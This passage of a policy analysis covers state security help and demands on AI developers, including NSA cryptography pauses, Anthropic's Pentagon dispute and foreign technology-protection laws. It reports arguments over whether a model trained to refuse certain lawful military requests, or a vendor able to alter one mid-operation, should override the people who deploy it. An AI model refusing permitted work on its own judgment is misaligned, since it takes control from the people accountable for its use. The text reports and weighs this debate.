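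Tillipman, also in Lawfare, expects government purchasing to make the system compulsory, which would turn early access into a contractual concession. An agency could start by giving a better score to bidders that have put their models through the review, and later refuse to consider any that haven't. Federal cloud security rules developed in much the same way, starting as guidance, then becoming a practical requirement and finally law. Contractors also pass requirements on to their suppliers, so a developer that never sells to the government could face them through a customer that does.

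Just Security published the contrary view that the order creates no permit system and that the administration couldn't lawfully create one without a statute, so the courts would quickly block any attempt. A licensing scheme might also raise free-speech problems if courts treat a model's software or outputs as protected speech. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) complains in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, also in Just Security, that the order has the structure of a workable system but doesn't require anyone to take part.

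Just Security is right about the order, but the Commerce Department used export controls instead when it acted against Anthropic, and those do rest on a statute. It lifted them after 18 days, which is very little time for a court case, and a developer with a model ready to sell may not be able to wait for a ruling.

Conner's argument is therefore stronger on how releases work in practice, although it rests mostly on two cases. One involved a company already in a legal fight with the administration over military use of its models, and Transformer raised the possibility that officials wanted to crush a company they disliked. Nobody knows what would happen if a developer on better terms with the White House refused.

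Developers might be better off with a formal licence, because they could read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the current approvals are opaque and "almost vibes-based".

### The NSA and the cryptography pauses

In autumn 2026 the government went beyond finished models and asked developers to stop research aimed at finding weaknesses in the encryption algorithms that protect banking, messages and much else online.

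VandeHei's Axios article, which interstice (2026) reposted on the forum LessWrong, describes private talks that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics involved in breaking encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause.

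VandeHei was unsure whether Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all paused work. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter told Reuters they had. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google nearly stopped its work in November. OpenAI's pause was also recent.

On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They were also restricting their customers' ability to look for such weaknesses.

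The NSA is considering rules that would go further than the pauses. People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, and the NSA would see any significant findings first. Developers would also have to limit what commercial users can discover. The agency has shown its proposals to the companies, but Reuters couldn't establish whether they would be binding, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. According to Reuters, they would be the strictest US restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control many advanced encryption programs.

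According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. This is the closest that any of these concessions comes to protecting a developer's secrets. A limit on outbound data would not stop the theft of a method of breaking an algorithm, because the method could fit into a short paper, so the surest protection is not to develop it.

But the pause doesn't protect the weights. If a model can find these weaknesses, a thief who copies it can remove its restrictions and use it to search for the weaknesses again. The developer still needs the same enclaves and two-person rules, and no report suggests that the NSA offered to help with them.

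The NSA's two jobs, defence and code-breaking, also conflict here. Suppose an AI company finds a flaw in a widely used algorithm and shows it to the NSA first. The agency could warn everyone who relies on the algorithm, or it could use the flaw to read foreign messages for a year before anyone else finds out. A developer that agrees to show the NSA such flaws first should ask for a date after which it may tell the people who maintain the algorithm.

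On a podcast broadcast on December 6, OpenAI chief Sam Altman called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said officials were right to claim the power to decide who sees what and when, Geo News reports. He treated encryption as an exception because the government has so much at stake in it, so his argument doesn't commit him to government control of other research.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, thinks the effort to control research will fail because foreign AI companies can freely do the research that Americans can't. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry heavyweights and independent experts insist research controls would hurt national security.

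Soghoian's objection is stronger against the proposed rules than against a short pause. Every month without a published attack gives banks and software makers more time to adopt newer encryption standards, which already exist. Google and Mozilla have sped up their moves to them. A pause could reasonably end once the most important systems have switched, but a clearance requirement has no natural end, and it would shut out the many foreign experts who work for American AI companies. One of Reuters' sources said some cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

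VandeHei also reported that the administration has privately "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased ones. The article doesn't name the models or give dates. Some may be ones already in the news, such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, so it is hard to know how much hidden regulation there has been. VandeHei called the government's handling of the encryption problem "smart, proactive thinking", but even a developer who agrees might want to know the rules before its next model is ready.

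### What a delay costs

The median gap between model releases reported in 2026 was 49 days. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. These numbers give a rough idea of how much developers lose from each delay.

| Delay | Length | Share of the 49-day gap | Share of the 90-day lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, from limited launch to reported approval | 12 days | 24% | 13% |
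| Fable 5, from withdrawal to return | 19 days | 39% | 21% |
| Early access under the June order | Up to 30 days | 61% | 33% |
| Early access under the earlier draft | Up to 90 days | 184% | 100% |
| Anthropic's cryptography pause, by early December | Nearly two months | Doesn't apply | About two thirds |

If a developer used the full 30 days for every model, it would spend about 60% of its time with a finished model that it couldn't yet sell. The delays wouldn't accumulate, because models would still come out 49 days apart, but customers would always be using a model a month older than necessary.

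If each new model brings in $5 million a day more than the one before it, a 30-day wait would cost the developer $150 million per release, or about $1.1 billion a year at roughly seven releases a year. The developer would lose less if customers put off their purchases, and more if they went to a competitor.

Its American rivals would face the same wait if they also took part, but developers of open models, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, would not. Stratfor warned in June that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies win foreign markets. That is a good reason to keep reviews short, particularly for a model only slightly better than the last one.

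The delay would also grow with each release if Nolan is right that developers' own staff would have limited access to a model during its review. Developers use their best models to build the next ones, so if researchers had to go back to an older model for a month, the next release and the one after it might also be late.

The comparison with China is less certain. The 90-day gap is in AI models' overall abilities, and the gap in code-breaking may be longer or shorter. The two-month pause also stopped only one kind of research, so it didn't use up two thirds of Anthropic's lead in other areas. But if Chinese developers are working on the same mathematics, two months is a large part of whatever lead the Americans had.

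The proposed clearance rule could easily do more damage than the pause. The average wait for a Top Secret clearance is 243 days, 2.7 times the estimated Chinese lag. The NSA could reduce the damage by letting people keep working under temporary clearances, or by applying the rule only to the few who work on attacks against widely used algorithms.

A thirty-day delay gives hospitals, banks and government agencies time to use a powerful model to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers get the same tool. That may well be worth a month of a developer's sales, but it benefits the public and doesn't make the developer's weights any safer. An official who wants early access for this reason should argue for it on those grounds, and shouldn't treat it as something the developer owes in return for help against spies.

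## When the protector is also a customer: limits on military use

A developer that relies on a government to vet its staff, test its defences or house its weights has more to lose when the same government wants to buy its model. If the developer refuses to allow a military use, officials could delay its staff's security clearances or assign their testers elsewhere. The developer could worry about this even if no official threatened it.

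In the United States, the protector and the customer are often the same department. The Pentagon includes the NSA and DCSA, which grants clearances. Emil Michael, who is building the government's system for AI breach reports, also negotiated with Anthropic over what the military could do with its models. Anthropic refused some of those uses, and its case is the best public evidence of the consequences of refusing.

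### From a $200 million contract to an ultimatum

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute, and the two sides mostly agreed on the facts it sets out. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. By January 2026 Claude Gov's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human making the decision.

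These limits didn't trouble the Pentagon at first. While they were in force, DCSA gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that the people who wrote surveillance law didn't anticipate what AI can do, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone.

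In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the Pentagon's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the company's limits on military use. Amodei, who had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, refused on February 26.

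### The designation

On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3.

Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude in one operation. Press reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

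Anthropic gave the court evidence that once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company can't change it, switch it off or see what users ask. Its two limits were therefore written terms that it had no technical means to enforce. The Pentagon later stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. But the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before they use it.

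This arrangement protects the military from its supplier, but it also leaves Anthropic unable to watch that copy of its weights for theft.

Michael was still trying to reach a deal after the designation. On March 4 he emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The email is hard to reconcile with his memo from two days earlier, which called Anthropic an unacceptable threat.

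### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, which send challenges to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. The law at issue, section 3252 of Title 10, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic.

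The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. The case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" will "manipulate" a product to deny its use. The majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion as saying that what matters is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version.

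The two courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Lin found retaliation for speech, while the majority in Washington found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. Their readings of the laws were compatible, because the 2018 definition is broader.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop deceptive sabotage. She warned that whoever replaces Anthropic could face the same choice between accepting the secretary's terms and being called a security threat. CCIA, a technology trade group that sided with Anthropic, similarly complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling treats open licensing terms like hostile acts.

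On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had apparently not decided by early December.

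For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including when a contractor supplies it. Lin's ruling lets other agencies buy Claude and lets military contractors use it for unrelated work.

### Did Anthropic's need for protection weaken its position?

The Pentagon and Anthropic were fighting over contract terms. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic* that emails released by the court show the two sides arguing about guardrails. The Pentagon wasn't seeking concessions in return for guarding Anthropic's weights, and nothing in the public record shows that it offered such protection or threatened to withdraw it. It first sought a contractual concession, which Anthropic could refuse by giving up the sale. The designation added a penalty for refusing, which made the demand much more like an imposed requirement.

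The penalty was also far larger than the contract, which was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of bans, including the wider ones that Lin blocked, could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times the contract's maximum annual value.

This case suggests that a developer can refuse the military and keep working with security agencies. In April 2026, while the dispute was in court, news reports said that the NSA had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model. White House officials also met Amodei that month to discuss working together on the model.

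But Anthropic didn't depend much on the state for security. It had built its own controls on access to weights and on outbound data, and it kept its best models on commercial systems. A developer would find it much harder to refuse the government as a customer if the government also owned the data centre holding its weights, as Nevo proposes.

Clearances could create a similar problem on a smaller scale. If the Pentagon excludes a company from classified work, the company may no longer be able to justify its facility clearance, and its staff could then lose access to classified warnings about spies. A developer can reduce this risk by finding a sponsor outside the Pentagon. It isn't publicly known whether DCSA has changed Anthropic's clearance.

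The claim that dependence makes refusal harder is therefore plausible, but nobody has tested it on a developer that truly depends on the state.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Other developers agreed to broader terms for classified networks, which usually run in separate government clouds. OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic and later published excerpts. Google's and xAI's terms are known only from press reports. The table shows the terms as first signed or reported in early 2026, plus an amendment OpenAI announced a few days after its deal.

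| Developer | Permitted use | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Means of enforcing the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused "all lawful uses" | No mass surveillance | No lethal autonomous warfare | Contract only |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance | Barred from directing them independently where law or policy requires human control | Contract, OpenAI's own safety software and its cleared staff |
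| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Says the system isn't intended for mass surveillance without proper human oversight | The same wording | Reportedly no right to veto lawful operations |
| xAI | All lawful uses | No separate limit reported | No separate limit reported | None reported |

OpenAI's terms look similar to Anthropic's, but the weapons limit depends on what law and policy require. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy on human control, the limit might permit more. OpenAI said it had prevented this by tying the contract to the laws and policies in force when it signed. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He runs a rival company that had just lost the business, so his opinion is weak evidence without the full contract.

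OpenAI may be better able than Anthropic to enforce its terms in practice. It said it would run the model in the cloud with its own safety software, which could block requests that break the terms. Anthropic had no comparable control over Claude Gov. OpenAI's staff might also notice signs of misuse, but outsiders have not been able to check how much they can see on a classified network.

Google's reported wording protects the company less than any other limit in the table. Saying a system "isn't intended" for a use is weaker than banning that use, and Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

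### What the law can force a developer to do

| Legal power | What it can compel | Whether a court has tested it on AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | A company must accept a government order and fill it before other customers' orders | No; Hegseth only threatened to use it |
| Exclusion under section 3252 | Buyers must keep a supplier out of national security systems | Yes; Lin struck it down in August 2026 |
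| Exclusion under the 2018 Act | The Pentagon and its contractors must keep a product out of Pentagon systems | Yes; the D.C. Circuit upheld it in September 2026, and Anthropic wants a rehearing |
| Export controls | A developer needs a licence before foreigners can use a model | No; Commerce lifted its June 2026 order before any court ruled on it |

Of these, only the Defense Production Act could directly force a developer to supply the military. The Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president require any company capable of filling a defence order to accept it. If a company wilfully refuses, it can face a fine or its managers can go to prison. Much of the Act is temporary, so a developer threatened with it should check whether Congress has kept the relevant powers in force.

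It is much less clear that the Act could remove a developer's limits. The Commerce Department's rules generally let a company reject an order for a product it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were regular terms, since every version of its Pentagon contract had included them. The government could have answered that Anthropic had already loosened its usual terms for the military, so those terms were negotiable.

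If Claude's training led it to refuse certain requests, deleting a clause from the contract wouldn't change that. The Pentagon would need Anthropic to train a different model, and Anthropic could say that it doesn't sell one. The company might also argue that the government can't force it to write something it objects to, but courts haven't settled how far free-speech protection covers AI models.

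In a 2023 executive order, President Biden also used the Act's information-gathering powers to make developers report how they protected the weights of their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Under such a rule, officials learn how a developer protects its weights but don't have to help improve that protection.

Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile. As Lin pointed out, using the Defense Production Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation implied that it was a danger.

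Exclusion and export controls can't force a developer to sell anything, but they can make refusing very expensive. An excluded developer loses government customers and sometimes contractors that don't want to maintain two versions of their products. Export controls can take away commercial customers too, as happened to Anthropic in June.

### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The government argues that because voters elect the president and Congress but not a software supplier, the people accountable for the military should decide whether to go ahead with a lawful use. Thayer (2026) makes a moderate version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepting that a company may criticise the government and decline its business but objecting when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical system.

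The argument is most persuasive during an operation. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander facing a swarm of drones can't wait for a company to approve an exception. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeals court's majority opinion, described the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

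Anthropic responds that lawful uses can still be unsafe. A developer knows from its own tests where its model fails, and an autonomous weapon that misidentifies a bus full of civilians does the same harm whether or not its use was authorised. Anthropic also argues that surveillance law is out of date. Agencies can lawfully buy many kinds of data about Americans, and AI could combine them into detailed profiles of millions of people at little cost.

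Both sides accept that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, and a limit agreed before the sale gives it time to do so. This addresses most of the government's concern about vendors interfering in operations. It doesn't fully address contractors that build Claude into their own products, which is why the appeals court accepted a "clean break". Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could handle those contractors, and the Pentagon never explained in its records why the rules couldn't.

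The government would have a stronger argument if only one company could supply a capability that the military badly needed, because that company's refusal would effectively set national policy. That was not the case in February 2026, when Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors. Anthropic's reliability argument will weaken if tests show that newer models make fewer lethal mistakes than people do, but better models won't weaken its objection to mass surveillance, because they would make that surveillance more effective.

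## Terms set by China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

Anthropic could argue with the Pentagon over terms, but in China, South Korea and the United Kingdom, laws or official orders set most of what a company must give up to keep valuable technology out of foreign hands. Britain also provides useful help without asking for anything in return.

### South Korea's list of protected technologies

Under a law first passed in 2006, South Korea's industry minister can designate a technology as a "national core technology". According to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, the technology must have high technical and economic value or strong growth potential, and its leak abroad must threaten serious harm to national security or the economy. Other ministries propose candidates, a government committee reviews them, and the minister is supposed to keep the list as short as possible.

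The list has more than 70 entries, most of them ways to make products such as memory chips, displays and ships. An AI developer would have to check whether any entry covers its weights or training methods.

Designation applies to the technology, so every company that holds it has the duties, whether or not it wanted protection. A company that was unsure whether it held such technology could always ask the ministry for a ruling, but it had good reason not to. Under amendments passed in December 2024, the authorities can require a company to seek a ruling, and a company found to hold a core technology must register, according to Chambers' *Amendments to Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology*.

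The state's control over exports and foreign takeovers depends on who paid for the research. If public money helped to develop the technology, the company needs the minister's approval. If not, it must report the deal in advance, and the minister can still stop it on security grounds. If a company completes a foreign merger without reporting it, the minister can suspend the deal or order the parties to reverse it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Both Technology "Exports" and "Leakage" Now Go Through Law Firms*. A developer offered a research grant under rules like these should weigh the money against the loss of control.

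Companies must also set up secure areas, control who enters them and promptly report any leak to the ministry and to the intelligence or police agencies. They can then ask those agencies for help. Staff must keep the technology secret, and they commit an offence if they hold on to copies after the company asks for them back. A separate 2022 law on strategic industries lets companies sign agreements that restrict key specialists' moves to foreign competitors. Companies can then ask the government for those specialists' travel records.

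Anyone who takes a national core technology abroad faces at least three years in prison. The maximum fine rose from 1.5 billion won to 6.5 billion won (between $4 million and $5 million) on July 22, 2025, Financial News reported. Prosecutors now have to prove only that the person knew the technology would be used abroad, not that the person intended it to be.

### What the chip prosecutions show

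The best-known recent case involves Samsung's process for making 18-nanometre memory chips. A court gave a former Samsung manager a heavy sentence for passing the process to CXMT, a Chinese chip maker. On appeal in September 2026, the manager admitted doing so for the first time and said the process CXMT used was Samsung's, according to *100% 삼성 것* ("100% Samsung's") (채, 2026).

A month earlier, the Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former employee of SK Hynix, another Korean chip maker. Wang (2026) reports in *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* that the employee had leaked secrets about camera sensors to Chinese companies while looking for a job, including at Huawei's chip unit. The sentence is half the minimum term for taking a national core technology abroad, but the case concerned trade secrets, so the minimum may not have applied.

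According to The Asia Business Daily, South Korean police referred 9 overseas technology leaks to prosecutors in 2021, 12 in 2022, 22 in 2023 and 27 in 2024. China was the destination in 20 of the 2024 cases. South Korea's spy agency has found more than 100 leaks in the past five years, nearly four in ten of them in semiconductors (The Korea Herald's *Nearly 4 in 10 S. Korean industrial technology leaks involve semiconductors* (2026)).

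Readers can't tell from these numbers whether the law deters theft, because police find more cases when they look harder, and they ran a 100-day crackdown in 2025. Both the Samsung and SK Hynix leaks also happened before the fines went up. According to *Битва за технологии памяти обостряется* (Dexter, 2026), the government is introducing prison terms of up to 30 years for espionage, so it evidently thinks the penalties are still too low. The source is a brief item on a Russian technology site, so anyone relying on the figure should check it against the Korean law.

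The Samsung case shows the limits of punishment, since the court could jail the manager but couldn't remove the process from CXMT's factories. A thief who steals a chipmaking process still has to build a factory and learn to run it, which gives the victim more time than a developer would have after losing its weights. Tough penalties should still help deter employees who plan to stay in the country.

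### Chinese controls on people and deals

China's measures are harder to describe accurately because the government has published some of them and anonymous sources have described the rest.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | How it became known |
|---|---|---|
| March | The chief executive of Manus, an AI company, couldn't leave China | Press reports |
| April 27 | Meta and Manus had to cancel their merger | Official notice |
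| May 26 | Top AI staff at private companies needed permission to travel abroad | Anonymous sources |
| July 1 | New rules on Chinese investment abroad took effect | Published regulation |
| September 15 | New grounds for banning citizens from leaving took effect | Published regulation |
| September 28 | Some spouses and children needed permission too | Anonymous sources |

Manus makes an AI agent that can code an app or prepare a budget. Its Chinese founders moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut its staff in China. In December 2025, Meta announced that it would buy the company for more than $2 billion. Four months later, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to cancel it, the state broadcaster CGTN reported in *China blocks foreign acquisition of Manus, orders transaction cancellation* (2026). By September,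 Manus was independent again under its founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. The law firm O'Melveny noticed that it referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company, which suggests that officials cared little about where Manus had registered. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026), a Beijing lawyer, makes an informed guess that the government wanted to keep the technology, data and engineers from an American competitor and to discourage other start-ups from moving to Singapore first.

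The review system behind the order dates from 2021. Foreign investors must notify the government before taking control of a Chinese business in a sensitive field, such as "key technologies" or important IT services. An investor can have control with much less than half the shares, because control includes the power to materially influence the company's decisions, staffing, finances or technology. As Zhou explains, officials have 15 business days for an initial review, 30 for a general review and 60 for a special review, which they can extend. They can then clear the deal, attach conditions or ban it.

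The travel rules come from State Council Order 841, which lets officials stop citizens from leaving China if they have broken technology export rules in ways that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security (*Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, translated by Sinocism, 2026). The order sets no maximum length for such a ban. Officials must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, but they can skip this when notice might affect national security. An engineer might therefore learn about a ban at the airport, without being told why.

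Lawyers disagree about how broadly the order applies. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, say it applies only after a violation, so nobody can lose the right to travel just for working in AI. CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), from a Japanese body that advises exporters, describes it as a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk. The translated text better supports the narrower reading. That may be little reassurance to an engineer, because the same officials decide what counts as a violation, and Song and Guan warn companies that even a conversation could transfer controlled technology.

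The reported travel limits go further than the published order. Bloomberg's sources said in May that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval before any trip abroad because the state considered them strategically important (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*). Reuters couldn't immediately verify this (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*). In September Bloomberg added that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives needed approval even for short trips. The family requirement isn't a blanket ban, and nobody outside the government seems to know how many families it covers, according to a Taiwanese summary of the report (黃, 2026, *怕都跑去美國？*).

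If the reports are accurate, officials are using some power other than the new exit-ban rule, which doesn't cover relatives or people who have done nothing wrong. China's internet regulator said the published rules are aimed at illegal activity and won't affect ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). In that statement, the regulator neither confirmed nor denied the separate approvals.

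None of this does much to protect model weights, since Alibaba and DeepSeek already publish the weights of many of their models. The travel limits protect what the companies' engineers know, but they may also lead ambitious researchers to leave early in their careers, before they become important enough to need permission. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) attributes this conclusion to Bloomberg.

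### British advice and the duty to notify

Two parts of Britain's intelligence services give companies free security advice. The National Protective Security Authority belongs to MI5, the domestic security service, and deals with spies, staff and buildings. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) belongs to GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, and deals with computer security. Together they publish Secure Innovation, a set of guides that help technology companies decide what to protect first and how to check investors and suppliers. A developer can download the guides without telling anyone.

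The NCSC also runs a free service called Early Warning. A company registers its internet addresses and domain names, most of which an outsider could find anyway, and the NCSC alerts it to signs of an attack on them. The company doesn't need clearances and doesn't have to admit inspectors or show anyone a model. Britain's AI Security Institute tests unreleased models, but a developer can refuse those tests and still use Early Warning.

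This help is fairly basic by the standards of a leading developer. The guides won't stop a state's best hackers, and a British company still needs a government sponsor to have its engineers checked against MI5's files, much as an American company does for similar checks. GCHQ, like the NSA, also has a conflict of interest between spying and defence.

The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires buyers, including British ones, to notify the government before they take a large stake in a company in any of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. The duty applies when the buyer's shares or votes would pass 25%, 50% or 75%, or when its votes would let it pass or block company resolutions. If a buyer fails to notify, the purchase has no legal effect. The buyer also risks a fine of up to £10 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and individuals can go to prison.

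The original regulations define the AI sector narrowly, covering companies that research or develop AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cybersecurity. A company that makes a general chatbot might once have argued that it did none of these, but that would be harder to argue now because leading models can find and fix software flaws. The government consulted in 2025 on revising the definitions, so a buyer would need to check the current wording.

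A foreign sovereign fund that buys 6% of a British developer doesn't have to notify the government, but the government can still examine the deal if the fund gains material influence over the company's policy. If the fund later raises its stake to 26%, it must notify the government and wait for clearance. The first review takes up to 30 working days, and a full investigation can add another 75. The total of 105 is the same as for China's three stages before any extension.

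A developer doesn't normally have to notify the UK government when it sells or licenses technology, but officials can examine such deals. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing image-sensing technology to a Chinese company. They could presumably do the same if a developer licensed its weights to a foreign buyer. A developer that wants certainty can notify the government voluntarily before it signs.

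The government received 1,143 notifications in the year to March 2025 and blocked or set conditions on only 17 deals. Google bought DeepMind, Britain's best-known AI company, in 2014, before the law existed.

### Four sets of terms

The differences are clearest when an engineer who knows a secret training method gets a job offer abroad. In China, the engineer may need permission to leave the country. South Korea lets the engineer leave, but taking a listed technology abroad is punishable by prison. Britain also lets the engineer leave, but passing a trade secret to a foreign state can bring up to 14 years in prison. The United States relies on similar criminal laws and on export rules that limit what the engineer may share.

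The four systems can't be reliably ranked by how well they prevent theft. South Korea publishes the leaks it catches and China says little about its own losses, so a longer list of Korean cases doesn't mean that Korean secrets are less safe. The companies also differ. Samsung can't easily move its factories, Manus could move its headquarters, and a British start-up may want a foreign buyer more than it wants protection. An American developer can sue the government and sometimes win, as Anthropic did in California, but a Chinese founder has much less chance of overturning an exit ban. A negotiator can borrow individual terms from these countries, but they may not work the same way elsewhere.

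| State | What it gives | What it takes | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Prosecution of leakers; official help after a reported leak | Registration, security duties, and reports or approval for exports and foreign takeovers | No, if it holds a listed technology; declining public research money may avoid the approval rule |
| China | A barrier to foreign buyers; no publicly known help with guarding weights | The freedom to sell to foreigners; reportedly, some employees' freedom to travel | No; moving to Singapore didn't help Manus |
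| United Kingdom | Free advice and attack alerts | Notice of large share purchases; a power to block deals | Yes for the advice, no for the screening |
| United States | Public threat warnings; more help for military suppliers and cleared staff | Limits on foreign owners for classified work; early access to models | Formally yes for both, but export controls can make refusal costly |

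## Choosing an agreement, limiting its price and checking that it works

American developers can still negotiate over most kinds of help, so they have to decide what sort of agreement to sign. A developer should choose the loosest agreement that provides the help it needs, because tighter agreements are harder to leave.

| Agreement | Protection it can unlock | What it binds the developer to | How the developer leaves | How the government leaves |
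|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary sharing of threat information | Warnings; legal cover for what the developer reports | Usually only confidentiality | Stops sharing | Stops sending warnings, or lets the legal cover lapse |
| Joint research agreement | Tests; research on better defences | Staff time, access and agreed rules on results | Usually gives notice | Usually gives notice |
| Classified contract | Secret warnings; services for military suppliers | Clearances, inspections, breach reports and limits on publication | Finishes the work or negotiates an early end | Ends the contract when it likes and pays for work done |
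| Statutory security standard | A minimum that also binds competitors | Whatever the law requires | Stops the regulated work, moves abroad or wins in court | Congress changes the law |
| Government-run project | Secure sites, guards, deep vetting and state-grade testers | Government control of the site and probably of the research | Possibly only by giving up its best model | Closes the project or hands it back |

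### Sharing warnings and doing research together

A developer can share threat information without a contract. It tells an agency what it has seen on its network, and the agency sends warnings back. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits and regulatory penalties when they do this. They need the protection because the data often includes personal or proprietary information about an attack's victims, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). The Act also lets companies share with one another, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* explains, so OpenAI could warn Anthropic directly about a hacking group.

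The Act is due to expire on December 11, 2026. Industry groups want Congress to extend it to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*), but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has resisted renewing it without changes. The Act already lapsed in September 2025, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) says that short renewals and occasional lapses make it hard for companies to plan. A developer can put its own confidentiality terms in a contract with an agency, but the contract can't stop a customer from suing.

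A joint research agreement suits work that takes longer, such as designing chips that resist tampering. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a plan to propose such partnerships with agencies like DARPA. US law already has a standard form, the cooperative research and development agreement. A federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but can't pay the company, and it can keep the results confidential for up to five years. Either side can typically leave on short written notice.

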